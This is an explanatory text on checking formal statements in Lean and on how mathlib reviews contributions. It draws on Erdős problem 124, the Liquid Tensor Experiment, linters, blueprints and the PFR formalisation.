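2. Add this up over all the bases. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, the entries smaller than x add up to at least x − 1.
3. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

The argument depends on the list containing 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. The original question, in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), excludes 1. The powers of each base d start at dᵏ for some k ≥ 1, and the bases must have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the smallest entry is then at least 3, so no sum equals 1 or 2 and Brown's criterion no longer applies.

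Erdős repeated the question in two problem collections in 1997 without excluding the number 1. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question, but called this pure speculation. He also found it odd that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors may have overlooked it.

The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, which did no harm because Aristotle's proof never used it. Alexeev described what he had proved as a faithful formalisation of a strengthening of the conjecture on Bloom's page, while Tao called it a weaker version of the problem. Both descriptions are fair, since Alexeev was comparing it with the website's wording and Tao with the 1996 question. The important discrepancy with the 1996 question therefore arose before anyone wrote any Lean, and even a perfect translation of the 1997 text would have contained it.

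Google DeepMind's corrected file, *Erdős Problem 124*, now contains both versions as separate theorems. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with a proof of the easy version, but as of May 2026 it credited nobody with a proof of the other.

Bloom found the discrepancy because he knew the 1996 paper; no program detected it. Buzzard's suspicion of short proofs is a useful reason to look harder, but it is limited as evidence. James Hanson objected in the same thread that no theorem guarantees that interesting statements have long proofs, and that nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

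Authors can spare readers this checking by stating which version they have proved. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a disproof of one form of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The package uses only the three standard axioms, but according to its notes, the theorem is weaker than another formal version of the disproof. Readers could not learn this from a list of axioms.

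### Reading the statement

The direct way to check a formal statement is to read it, then every definition it mentions, then every definition those mention, and so on. The reader can skip any definition that appears only inside a proof.

Human review does not catch every incorrect formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to read each contribution, but a later audit of 100 of its statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one of those three could be mistaken for a proof of the intended claim.

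Readers can also mistake a harmless difference for an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image as the whole space. With the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, such a subspace exists in infinite dimensions too. The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the textbook's.

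### Testing the definitions

Reading every definition behind a formal statement is impractical when those definitions depend on many layers of others. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz met this problem while leading the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised the theorem Peter Scholze had asked people to verify, and they discuss it in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023). Their final statement takes about two lines of Lean, but those lines depend on several thousand definitions, most of them in mathlib.

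The theorem's conclusion is that certain groups, called Ext groups, are zero. Ext is a standard construction in algebra that takes two objects and a number i and produces a group, which for i = 1 describes the ways of combining the two objects into a larger one. Commelin and Topaz observe that malicious contributors to the project could have defined Ext to be always zero. The theorem would then look the same but be trivially true. An honest mistake in the definition could have a similar effect, although they consider this rare. A mathematician who writes a formal proof has a mental picture of the objects involved, and a badly wrong definition will usually make the expected argument fail.

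One proposed check for a formal definition is a "duck test". If the definition has the properties that mathematicians expect, it is probably the right one, just as something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. It is not a proof, and no formal proof could show that a definition matches an idea in someone's head. But Lean checks that the definition has each property, and a reader can understand a list of these properties without reading the underlying definitions.

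The Liquid Tensor Experiment has a folder of such tests, covering every object in its main theorem. Three of them show how much the strength of a test can vary:

- The real numbers in Lean form a conditionally complete linearly ordered field, which means roughly that they have the usual arithmetic and order and no gaps. This settles the matter, because mathematicians have long known that any two such fields are essentially the same.
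- Ext for i = 1, applied to two copies of the integers modulo n, gives the integers modulo n. This rules out the evil definition whenever n is greater than 1, since the answer is not zero. It is still only one family of values.
- The p-Banach spaces in the theorem, which are a kind of vector space, can have a norm (a measure of length) for which multiplying a vector by λ multiplies its length by |λ|ᵖ. Ordinary length has p = 1. The test would expose a definition that had used ordinary length by mistake.

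Someone determined to cheat could pass the Ext test with a definition that gives the right answer for familiar groups and zero for the groups in the theorem. It is much harder to fake a definition that satisfies general laws. While building Ext, the contributors also specified that it should agree with a simpler construction at i = 0 and fit into long exact sequences, which relate its values for different objects. These laws determine Ext completely when combined with the requirement that it vanish for i > 0 whenever its first input is of a type called projective.

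Commelin and Topaz wrote with honest colleagues in mind, who choose tests to inform the reader. When a stranger or an AI system supplies both the definition and its tests, readers should write their own tests, including negative ones. A definition of "prime" that every number satisfied would pass any test of the form "7 is prime" but fail the test "8 is not prime".

Testing also catches much simpler errors. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the problem with the polynomial definition that nothing satisfied. *Formal Conjectures* now encourages contributors to test every new definition. It contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop basic facts about new definitions, together more than a third of the collection. But people can only test the cases they think of, and if they forget a case such as zero when writing a definition, they are likely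 to forget it again when testing.

### Comparing, refuting and flagging

Another check is to write the definition in two ways and prove that they agree. The problem collection ProofNet originally defined "perfect set" itself, because mathlib had no definition of it then, and a later version uses mathlib's. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the two are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent. That proof would fail if either version contained a slip that the other lacked, but it can't detect a misunderstanding that both versions share. If two people had independently formalised Erdős's 1997 wording of problem 124, their statements would have been equivalent, but neither would have expressed the 1996 problem.

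One can also try to disprove the statement. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly attempts proofs and disproofs across the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and most of the results that people then inspect turn out to come from misformalised statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) used a similar approach on 200 Lean statements of research problems. One AI reviewer compared each statement with its source clause by clause, while another looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or disprove. After up to two rounds of repairs, both reviewers passed 139 statements without comment and found only minor problems in the other 61. Since both reviewers were AI systems, they could make the same mistakes. Lean provided stronger evidence by accepting proofs of 50 of the statements, all of problems already solved. Those 50 are therefore provable, though they could still be weaker than intended.

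Failing to disprove a formal statement is only weak evidence that it says what was meant. AlphaProof made ten runs over the 100 statements in the audit described above and disproved none, although the auditors judged four unprovable as written. A statement that is too weak but true has no disproof. The only sign of the error is a proof that comes too easily, and for an open problem such a proof may equally be a real discovery. *Formal Conjectures* therefore has people inspect the statement whenever a proof of an open problem arrives.

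Linters can flag known sources of error in formal statements. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype for mathlib that warns about subtraction of natural numbers when no positivity assumption is in scope. Another linter reports hypotheses that a proof never uses, which can reveal an extra condition like the one in problem 124. Neither linter can detect a statement about the wrong subject.

It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can change it to fit the proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem in 2026, others confirmed both with formal proofs of statements that were already in *Formal Conjectures*. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle write the formal proof but wrote the final statement himself, "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted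 Mathematical Problem Solving*. Like comparator, settling the statement early does not help if the statement was wrong from the start.

### How much is left to read

When a theorem has a short statement about simple objects, a reader has very little left to check once Lean has accepted the proof, however long the proof is. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) includes a Lean proof, just over 4,000 lines long, that one algebraic law does not imply another. To know what the proof establishes, a reader needs to read perhaps ten lines, which give the two laws, each a single equation, and the definition of a magma (a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third).

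Fermat's Last Theorem is a more extreme example. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A reader might have to check 20 lines, including the definitions of addition and powers, while Anthropic's formalisation has 13 million lines.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment is at the other end of the scale. If "several thousand" definitions means 3,000, and a reader who knows the field needs three minutes for each, reading them all would take 150 hours, or about four working weeks. That may still be less work than refereeing the proof, but few people would do it. If a tenth of the definitions belong to the project and the reader trusts mathlib for the rest, the reading would take 15 hours. A reader who finds the tests convincing needs to read only the two-line statement and a short file for each object in it, which an expert could probably do in an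 afternoon.

How much checking this saves depends on how far one trusts mathlib's definitions. Over the years, contributors have proved thousands of theorems about the library's central concepts, and a serious mistake in one of those definitions would probably have made some expected theorem unprovable. A definition added last week has no such history and needs a careful reading before others build on it.

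## How mathlib reviews a contribution

A maintainer has to approve every change to mathlib, so definitions are read carefully before they enter the library. By the time a person reads a pull request, Lean has usually accepted its proofs, and other programs have caught many of the smaller faults. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the result belongs in the library and whether others will be able to use it.

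### From opening to merge

In *Steps after first approval in pull request?*, Rahman (2025) asked on Zulip why his first pull request to mathlib seemed to have stalled. He had opened it the day before to add a single lemma, and somebody had already approved it on GitHub, but that approval was only one of several steps.

According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, CI first builds each pull request automatically, because everything in the main copy must compile without errors and contain no `sorry`. Baanen and colleagues add that CI checks for extra axioms and for code that manipulates Lean's environment, its table of accepted declarations. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) names lean4checker as the program that guards against such manipulation.

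A script then posts a comment summarising how the request affects the rest of the library, and updates it whenever the author changes the code. The comment lists renamed lemmas, so that reviewers can check that the old names will keep working for a while. It also shows which files now import more of the library, and whether the request adds to mathlib's technical debt, meaning known shortcuts that somebody will have to fix later.

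Another script labels the request by subject, for example `t-topology`. Other labels determine whether it appears on the review queue, the list where many reviewers look for work. A request drops off the queue if it conflicts with something merged since, depends on another unmerged request, or needs changes from its author. Reviewers often start with requests labelled `easy`, which must be very small. An `easy` request normally changes no more than 25 lines, adds no definitions and doesn't change the statement of an existing theorem. Kyle Miller, who answered Rahman's question, removed the label from Rahman's request, remarking that even this one lemma could take a couple of minutes to evaluate.

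The request also needs a reviewer who knows the subject. A file lists each reviewer's areas of expertise. In August 2025, a program was experimentally using this list to assign requests, taking into account how much work each reviewer could take on. Maintainers can also use the subject labels to find the areas where requests wait longest and recruit reviewers there.

Anyone may comment on a request, including people with no formal role. If a commenter asks for changes, the label `awaiting-author` keeps the request off the queue until the author has made them, and this can happen several times. Rahman had assumed that there were two kinds of approval. There are three, and only a maintainer's leads directly to a merge:

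| Who approves | How | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | GitHub's approval button | Reviewers take the opinion into account |
| A reviewer | the comment "maintainer merge" | Maintainers get a notification and usually look at the request sooner |
| A maintainer | the comment "bors merge" | The request joins the queue for merging |

A maintainer who wants only small final changes can delegate the request, which lets the author send it for merging without another approval. David Loeffler gave Rahman's lemma its "maintainer merge" about four hours after Rahman asked.

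In the last step, a bot called bors builds mathlib with the approved change and merges the change only if it passes all the tests. CI has already tested the request, but the main copy may have changed since then. Suppose one request deletes a lemma that nothing uses, and another request begins to use it. Each passes its tests separately, but the library would not build with both merged. Bors catches the problem because it tests the second request against a copy that already includes the first.

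### What people judge

The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists what reviewers should consider, roughly from easiest to hardest: style, documentation, location, possible improvements and fit with the library. New reviewers can comment on the first two or three. Reviewers generally need several months to get to know mathlib before they can judge fit.

Names matter because mathlib has hundreds of thousands of theorems, and people need to be able to guess what a lemma is called before they have seen it. One of the guide's examples is a lemma stating that the inverse of an invertible element times the element is 1. A newcomer might call it `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1`, but its name in the library is `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. The conventions prescribe `mul` for multiplication, and the prefix `IsUnit` groups the lemma with other facts about invertible elements.

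Every definition must come with a description in ordinary language. A linter can check that the description exists, but a reviewer has to judge whether it is accurate by comparing it with the Lean code. In doing so, the reviewer may also notice that the definition does not mean what its author intended.

The question of where a fact belongs came up when a contributor was writing a file about norms (measures of size) on the unitization of an algebra, a construction that adds an element behaving like 1. The file included the fact that a unitization has at least two elements, which has nothing to do with norms. The command `#find_home` suggests a suitable place for such a fact, in this case an earlier file about algebra. A Lean file can use only what it imports, so if the fact had stayed in the file about norms, an algebraist who needed it would have had to import a good deal of analysis. Lean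 also can't compile a file until it has checked everything the file imports, so careless imports slow the build for everyone. Reviewers sometimes miss such imports. For example, one merged request made a basic file about normed spaces import the theory of operator norms, and a later request had to undo this.

Reviewers also check whether mathlib already has the result, perhaps in a more general form under another name. They can paste the statement into a file that imports the whole library and run the tactic `exact?`, which searches for a matching theorem. If it does exist, the guide recommends thanking the contributor and pointing to the existing lemma, since this may be the person's first pull request and calling the result useless could discourage them from contributing again.

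A valid proof may still need rewriting. One reviewer asked whether a contributor could use an existing lemma, `Algebra.adjoin_le`, and this reduced ten lines of tactics to three lines of proof. The change makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to the people who must repair the proof when something else in the library changes.

According to the guide, choosing the best definition is very difficult, but a rule of thumb is to avoid dependent types (types that mention a value) where possible. The standard example is the type of lists of length n. If Lean builds the length into the lists themselves, a list of length n + m and one of length m + n have different types, and people must convert one before they can ask whether the two are equal. The guide's definition is instead an ordinary list with a proof that its length is n. People can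 set the proof aside and work with the plain list, for which mathlib has many theorems.

Reviewers may ask for a more general theorem if the literature has one and mathlib already contains the concepts it needs. This is more work for the contributor, but it may save someone from replacing the narrower version later. Finally, reviewers consider whether the result belongs in the library. Merging it commits the community to maintaining it, and the guide gives no reason to accept that burden for something nobody will use. A reference to published mathematics counts as some evidence that people will use it.

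Many merged contributions to mathlib changed after they first built. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) collects versions of pull requests that passed the build checks, including the final versions of 11,409 merged requests. For 3,687 of these, about a third, it also has an earlier version that built but was revised before the merge. The true share may be higher, because build records are missing for part of the library's history. Contributors also revise their work without being asked, so the figure does not show how many of the revisions were due to reviewers.

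### Leaving routine checks to linters

In 2020, van Doorn and colleagues introduced a package of linters that examine each definition or theorem after Lean has filled in its details, so they can catch mistakes that are hard to see in the source text. By August 2025, mathlib had 26 syntax linters, which check each command as a person writes it, and its dependencies supplied 10 more. It also used 17 environment linters, which check all the finished declarations together at the end.

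One environment linter checks lemmas marked for the tactic `simp`, which rewrites expressions from the inside out. Suppose someone marks the lemma f(0 + x) = g(x). Given f(0 + a), `simp` first uses another lemma to replace 0 + a with a. The result, f(a), doesn't match the marked lemma, so `simp` will never use that lemma. The left side of a marked lemma must therefore be in simp-normal form, the form `simp` leaves when it can do nothing more. The linter runs `simp` on the left side and gives a warning if other lemmas can simplify it.

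The first version of the linter found more than a hundred faulty lemmas in mathlib. All had valid proofs, but `simp` could not use them. Some had worked in their own file until another contributor, in a later file, marked a lemma for `simp` that simplified their left side. A reviewer could not have found this later conflict by reading the original pull request.

The "flexible" linter looks for proofs that are likely to break. It would object to this one:

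```lean
example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : a + 0 = b := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

Here `simp` turns the goal into a = b, and `rw [h]` finishes the proof by using the hypothesis h to replace a with b. But `simp` is a flexible tactic, whose result depends on which lemmas people have marked for it, while `rw` is rigid and works only on a particular expression. If someone marks a new lemma that lets `simp` go further, there may be no a left for `rw` to replace, and the proof fails even though nobody has edited it. Writing `simp [h]` instead avoids this, because `simp` then uses h and finishes the proof itself. The linter makes exceptions for tactics such as `ring`, which work on many kinds of goals but leave them in a predictable form.

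The prototype linter "papercut" warns about subtraction of natural numbers. Unlike the other two linters, it concerns what a statement means, so it can't reliably detect mistakes. The warning is a nuisance when an author wants subtraction that stops at 0. Assuming that n is positive would presumably silence the warning, even though n − 3 still gives 0 when n is 2. The linter's main use is to alert newcomers to a convention they may not know.

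Linters also enforce much of mathlib's style guide, which covers things like line length and spacing, so reviewers don't need to discuss such details. In 2020 van Doorn and colleagues found the effect of their linters hard to quantify, but they reported that maintainers could spend more time on the deeper parts of a submission and that inexperienced contributors worried less about subtle mistakes. They had written the linters themselves, so this is weaker evidence than the hundred faulty lemmas. Contributors can exempt a declaration from a particular test if they have a good reason.

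### Deprecation and technical debt

Reviewers often ask for better names or more general theorems, and contributors reorganise old parts of the library as it grows. These changes can break other people's code. Inside mathlib, a change must pass CI before it can be merged, so its author has to repair whatever it breaks. But many large formalisation projects import mathlib into their own repositories, and mathlib's tests don't check whether those projects still compile after a change.

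The deprecation system makes the most common changes easier to handle. When someone renames a theorem, the old name continues to work for several months, and anyone who uses it gets a warning with the new name. Renamed files need different treatment because Lean looks for imported files before it can show such a warning, and a missing file would stop the build. The old file therefore stays in place and imports the right material, and a linter suggests what to import instead. Baanen and colleagues argue that without such help, keeping up with mathlib could become so laborious that people could no longer contribute their projects' results to it.

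Some problems have to be fixed later. The conversion to Lean 4 produced many of these, since volunteers were converting about a dozen files a day and had no time to perfect each one. Where they couldn't translate something faithfully, they left a "porting note" describing the problem and their workaround. When they finished in the summer of 2023, mathlib contained well over 5,000 of these notes. Pietro Monticone organised and classified them in early 2024, and three other contributors dealt with more than two thirds of them in the first quarter of 2025. About 1,500 remained in August 2025. Many notes became obsolete when Lean gained new features, so not all of the decline reflects repairs to mathlib.

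A script counts the remaining notes and other known shortcuts every week and posts the result on Zulip. The summary comment on each pull request shows how that request would change the count, so a reviewer can ask the author not to add to it. Baanen and colleagues warn that the count may be subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. People may fix what the script counts and neglect debt that is harder to count, such as badly organised folders or unwritten policies. The community keeps a separate discussion thread for such problems.

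### How much review mathlib can provide

In July 2022, long before AI-written submissions became a concern, the maintainers announced a "queue crisis". Commelin (2022), in *PSA*, wrote on their behalf that neglected pull requests were causing stress and holding up other work. Mathlib had 25 maintainers, who were also responsible for the website, the chat site and the test servers. That September, Commelin (2022), in *mathlib organization*, explained that appointing another maintainer was a bigger decision than necessary because there was no way to give someone only part of the job. It was also often unclear who was handling a pull request, since people felt that anyone who had commented a few times had claimed it.

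The maintainers responded by creating a separate team of reviewers and introducing subject labels. Commelin compared maintainers to journal editors. A reviewer would examine a request in detail, and a maintainer would then check only that it suited the library as a whole. Nine people joined the new team that month.

The arrangement has saved the maintainers a good deal of work. In January 2025 Rothgang counted 4,986 recently merged requests. Reviewers had recommended 1,659 of them, about one in three, before they were merged. Baanen and colleagues gave the same proportion for the year to August 2025. A maintainer still has to look at each recommended request, but can rely on the reviewer's detailed reading.

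The number of maintainers changed little during 2025. Rothgang reported 28 in January, Baanen and colleagues reported about 30 in August, and Rothgang reported 26 among 53 reviewers in *Growing mathlib* in October. Most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervisory duties. The number of people who had ever contributed to mathlib roughly tripled between the end of 2021 and October 2025. Many are no longer active, so the burden on each maintainer has probably grown, but it has not tripled.

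The number of open requests has risen too. An early version of the *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* showed 1,065 on 16 September 2024. Kevin Buzzard told Rahman in March 2025 that there were 1,300 besides his own, and by August there were about 1,500, roughly 40 per cent more than eleven months earlier.

However, most open requests are not waiting for a reviewer. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* reports a backlog of about 300 requests, with a median wait of around two weeks. The roadmap is undated, but Xie and colleagues cite it for mathlib's size of over 1.9 million lines, which matches August 2025. If the backlog and the total number of open requests were counted at about the same time, only one open request in five was in the backlog. The others may have been unfinished, failing their tests, blocked by another request or waiting for their authors.

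Some requests also wait much longer than the median. Baanen and colleagues reproduce part of a dashboard page headed "Stale unassigned PRs on the review queue". One request on it, which defines a structure from computer science called the free monad, had 146 comments and two approvals. It had been in review for 66 days with nobody assigned to it. When the maintainers reorganised in 2022, they hoped that no request would go for long without someone responsible for it.

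Commelin and Rothgang had built the dashboard to make such cases visible. Commelin (2024) introduced it in *queueboard* as a way to remove bottlenecks in review. GitHub shows when somebody last updated a request, but even a passing comment counts as an update. In 2022 Filippo Nuccio had pointed out that this put requests under active discussion far down the queue, because the queue listed the least recently updated requests first. The dashboard calculates the total time each request has waited for review, excluding periods when its author was making changes. By March 2026, the Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* had pages for several kinds of user, including one for maintainers with little time that lists requests needing only their approval. A triage team uses the dashboard to find stuck requests and move them along.

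Funding for reviewing has since become available. A gift from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, helped set up the Mathlib Initiative, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*. The Initiative planned a professional editorial team of research mathematicians who know mathlib well. Its target for September 2026 was to answer authors within a week in 90 per cent of review rounds.

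### Bottleneck and gatekeeping

In its roadmap, the Mathlib Initiative calls the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth". Ilin (2024) asked in *mathlib PR etiquette* how to get two pull requests reviewed after a week without a response, and Edward van de Meent replied that reviewing and merging could take weeks or months. Delays also create more work for authors, who have to update pull requests that conflict with later changes to the library.

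One could also object that a small group has too much control over a library on which many people depend. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but reviewers have to judge whether a theorem is general enough, because no program can. The review guide describes the question of whether a contribution fits mathlib's "design and collective vision" as vague. A newcomer may find it hard to tell a sound objection from a reviewer's personal taste. Under the 2022 plan, the existing maintainers also choose the new ones. But the plan moved many of their private discussions into public channels, so contributors can at least see how they reached a decision.

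The maintainers' main reply is that somebody has to make these decisions if mathlib is to remain one connected library. Lean usually allows several valid ways to set up a piece of mathematics, and Baanen and colleagues stress that some are much easier to use than others. If each contributor chose independently, the results would all be correct but often would not work together. The maintainers also see review as a way of teaching. Newcomers can propose changes without fear of overlooking something important, because an experienced user will read their code, and they learn the library's methods from the comments. Damiano Testa, who went on to write many of mathlib's linters and scripts, answered the announcement of the queue crisis by saying that he was usually much happier with his work after review, even if the process was slower than he would have liked.

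This is a good argument for having reviewers, but it doesn't justify a wait of two months, during which the author learns nothing. The maintainers don't defend the delays and have spent years trying to shorten them. The charge of gatekeeping is weaker than it would be for a journal, because no maintainer can stop anyone from publishing a Lean proof. An author whose theorem mathlib rejects can put it in a separate repository, where Lean will check it in the same way. But the author then has to update the proof alone as mathlib changes, whereas anyone whose change breaks a proof inside mathlib has to fix it. The maintainers are therefore deciding which results the community will maintain, and about 30 people could not promise to maintain everything.

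### Libraries with looser connections

The Archive of Formal Proofs, the collection of proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, requires less agreement among its contributors than mathlib does. People submit separate articles, much as they would to a journal. An article can build on earlier ones, but its definitions do not have to fit a single design for the whole archive. The archive can hold two articles that define graphs differently. Baanen and colleagues report that new submissions must satisfy the archive's linters, but existing articles need not.

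This makes it easier to accept a large, self-contained piece of work, such as the verification of a particular algorithm. But later users have to connect the two definitions of a graph before they can combine theorems from both articles. In mathlib, a reviewer would try to resolve this before merging the second definition, so its author would wait longer. Not all connected libraries started with strict review, though, and Mizar's library made review mandatory only in 2006.

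Kim Morrison and Commelin have proposed a library for AI-generated mathematics, called "merely true", that would relax review much further than the Archive of Formal Proofs does. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, quotes the proposal in full. Contributors would have to be identifiable, but a program would merge their work as soon as it passed CI, without any human review. Nobody would check for duplicates, generality or documentation. Whenever mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the organisers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that its author or someone else would repair it. The blogger likes the idea of having no reviewers but worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish.

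## Dividing a large proof among many contributors

Formalising a long proof can take far more work than one person has time for. A mathlib contributor usually adds a few finished lemmas to a working library, but a group formalising a large theorem starts with many of the lemmas missing. It has to split the proof into pieces that strangers can work on at the same time and that fit together at the end. Groups that use Lean do this by writing down the statements of the lemmas before proving them.

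### Using a lemma before anyone has proved it

Here is a small theorem about whole numbers: if n is odd and not a multiple of 3, then n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 24. For example, 5² is 24 + 1 and 7² is 48 + 1. Its proof breaks into four lemmas, the last of which is the theorem itself:

- Lemma A: k(k + 1) is even for every k, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.
- Lemma B: if n is odd, n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8. To see this, write n as 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1, and by Lemma A, 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.
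- Lemma C: if n is not a multiple of 3, n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3.
- Lemma D: if n is odd and not a multiple of 3, n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 24. By Lemmas B and C, n² − 1 is a multiple of both 8 and 3, and therefore of 24.

Suppose Lemma B is already in the project under the name `sq_mod_eight`, but nobody has proved Lemma C. Somebody can still prove Lemma D:

```lean
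theorem sq_mod_three (n : Nat) (h : n % 3 ≠ 0) : n ^ 2 % 3 = 1 := by
  sorry

theorem sq_mod_24 (n : Nat) (h2 : n % 2 = 1) (h3 : n % 3 ≠ 0) :
    n ^ 2 % 24 = 1 := by
  have b := sq_mod_eight n h2
  have c := sq_mod_three n h3
  omega
```

The symbol `%` stands for the remainder, `have` records a fact for later use, and `omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic that can prove the last step. Lean accepts this proof of Lemma D and warns only about the `sorry` in Lemma C. The person who wrote the proof had to know the statements of Lemmas B and C, but not why they are true. Whoever proves Lemma C does not need to know that Lemma D exists, and nobody has to change the proof of Lemma D afterward.

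The author of an ordinary paper can also assume a lemma and prove it later. But when two people share the work, they may interpret the lemma slightly differently and find out only at the end that their parts don't fit. In Lean, both work from the same formal statement, and each time Lean builds the project, it checks that their parts fit. Slides published by the Topos Institute (2022) describe this as insurance for contributors, who can choose a part that suits them without understanding the proof as a whole.

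### The blueprint

A project with hundreds of lemmas also needs a plan that shows what each lemma is for and which ones are free to work on. Patrick Massot developed software for such plans in 2020. According to its documentation, *Lean blueprints*, he made it for the Sphere Eversion Project, which was about turning a sphere inside out without creasing it. A blueprint is a human-readable proof plan whose definitions and lemmas are linked to their Lean counterparts. People build one in four steps:

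1. A mathematician writes out every definition, lemma and proof in ordinary mathematical language, as a LaTeX file.
2. For each statement and each proof, the writer lists the definitions and lemmas it needs, using the command `\uses`. The two lists are separate because a statement often needs much less than its proof.
3. When someone has written a statement in Lean, they add its Lean name with `\lean` and mark it as done with `\leanok`. When the proof is finished, they mark that with `\leanok` too.
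4. The software turns the file into a website and draws a dependency graph. Each definition or lemma is a node, with arrows to the results that use it.

The colours of the graph show what people can work on. A node's border shows the status of the statement. It is orange if the text needs more detail before anyone can write the statement in Lean, blue if the statement is ready to write, and green if someone has written it. The fill shows the status of the proof. It is blue if all the statements the proof relies on are in Lean, light green if someone has proved the lemma from those statements, and dark green if everything the lemma depends on is also proved.

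Suppose a project on the theorem about n² has reached this point:

| Lemma | Proof uses | Stated in Lean | Proved in Lean | Border | Fill | Open task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | yes | no | green | blue | prove it |
| B | A | yes | yes | green | light green | none |
| C | nothing | no | no | blue | blue | state it, then prove it |
| D | B and C | yes | no | green | none | none yet |

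Volunteers can now prove Lemma A or state Lemma C. Lemma B is only light green because its proof relies on Lemma A. Nobody can finish Lemma D yet, since its proof uses Lemma C, which hasn't been stated in Lean. As soon as someone states Lemma C with a `sorry` in place of its proof, one person can prove it while another proves Lemma D. All four nodes will be dark green once Lemmas A, C and D have proofs, whatever order people finish them in.

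The colours are reliable only if people update the file correctly, because `\leanok` is the writer's claim that something is finished. The software can check that every Lean name in the blueprint exists, but a person has to check that each Lean statement means the same as the text beside it. A reader still needs to run `#print axioms` to confirm that the final theorem has a complete proof.

Alex Kontorovich has questioned whether the blueprint should be separate from the Lean code. In January 2024 he and Ian Jauslin were trying out a tool that lets people write the blueprint's text as comments in the Lean file, to avoid switching between two documents. In the thread *blueprint changes*, Massot (2024) replied that the consensus was to keep the text separate, so that people who know no Lean can write and maintain it. Kontorovich agreed that his approach wouldn't suit every project, but he had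 found that an AI coding assistant often produced the right Lean statement when the text was directly above it. A project led by people who already write Lean loses little by combining the two, but there is more reason to follow Massot's advice if the project hopes to recruit other mathematicians to write the plan.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In slides from September 2025, Bolan and colleagues describe the now-standard setup for a joint formalisation: a GitHub repository with a blueprint, an open forum for sharing out tasks, and pull requests from the public, which CI checks. The earliest project they list is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised the theorem that Peter Scholze wanted checked.

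Johan Commelin hesitated before taking on the proof. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he might spend two years on it and then hear from other mathematicians that they already knew the result, because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important, and Scholze did so in a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020.

The group began by writing the statement of its first target, a technical result called Theorem 9.4, in Lean. Commelin, Topaz and Buzzard had done this by 20 January 2021. In a thread titled *liquid tensor experiment*, Commelin (2021) then described two strands of work that people could pursue independently, one of which was the proof of this theorem. The project's description, *lean liquid*, dates the announcement of that proof to 28 May 2021 and the completion of the second half to 14 July 2022. Together the two halves prove the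 theorem Scholze had posted about nineteen months earlier.

The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* names 18 people who worked on the formalisation, including Commelin, who led it, and Topaz, who contributed much of the algebra. It also says the project relied on continuous mathematical support from Scholze. Not every contributor had to understand the whole argument, but they could always ask somebody who did.

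### The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture

The formalisation of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture went much faster. The conjecture is about binary strings of equal length, added digit by digit without carrying. If adding pairs of strings from a set A gives at most K times as many different sums as there are strings in A, then A has a simple structure: one can cover it with at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a subgroup no larger than A. A subgroup here is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members.

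In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture for characteristic 2 in a 33-page paper. In *Proof assistants (part 2)*, Watkins (2025) reports that about thirty people formalised the proof in around three weeks. Some were computer scientists, and others simply enjoyed solving puzzles.

When the project finished on 5 December, Tao (2023) estimated in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* that he had written about 5 per cent of the code. He had spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating the other contributors. Yaël Dillies had got the project running within 48 hours. About three times a week, Tao posted an update on the outstanding tasks, and volunteers claimed them in the same thread. Buzzard recalled only one case of two people working on the same thing. He suggested giving each node a GitHub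 page where people could claim it in real time. The Equational Theories Project later automated the claiming of tasks.

Much of the work had little to do with the paper's new ideas. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines, all on standard facts about entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is) from an appendix to the paper. According to Bolan and colleagues, the last result the project needed was that the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} have no members in common.

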